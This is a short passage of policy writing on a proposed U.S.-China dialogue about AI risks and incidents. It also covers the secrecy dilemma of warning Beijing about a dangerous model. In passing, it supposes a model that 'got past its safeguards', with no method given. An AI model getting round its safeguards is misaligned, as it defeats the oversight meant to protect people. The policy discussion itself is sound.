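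In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose regular meetings with a narrow scope, based partly on existing talks between the U.S. and Chinese militaries about encounters at sea. Officials who already know one another may be quicker to believe a warning in a crisis.

Secrecy would remain a problem even then. To warn Beijing properly about a dangerous model, American officials might have to reveal what it can do and how it got past its safeguards. Chinese intelligence services would also find that information useful, so Washington may be least willing to give the most valuable warnings.
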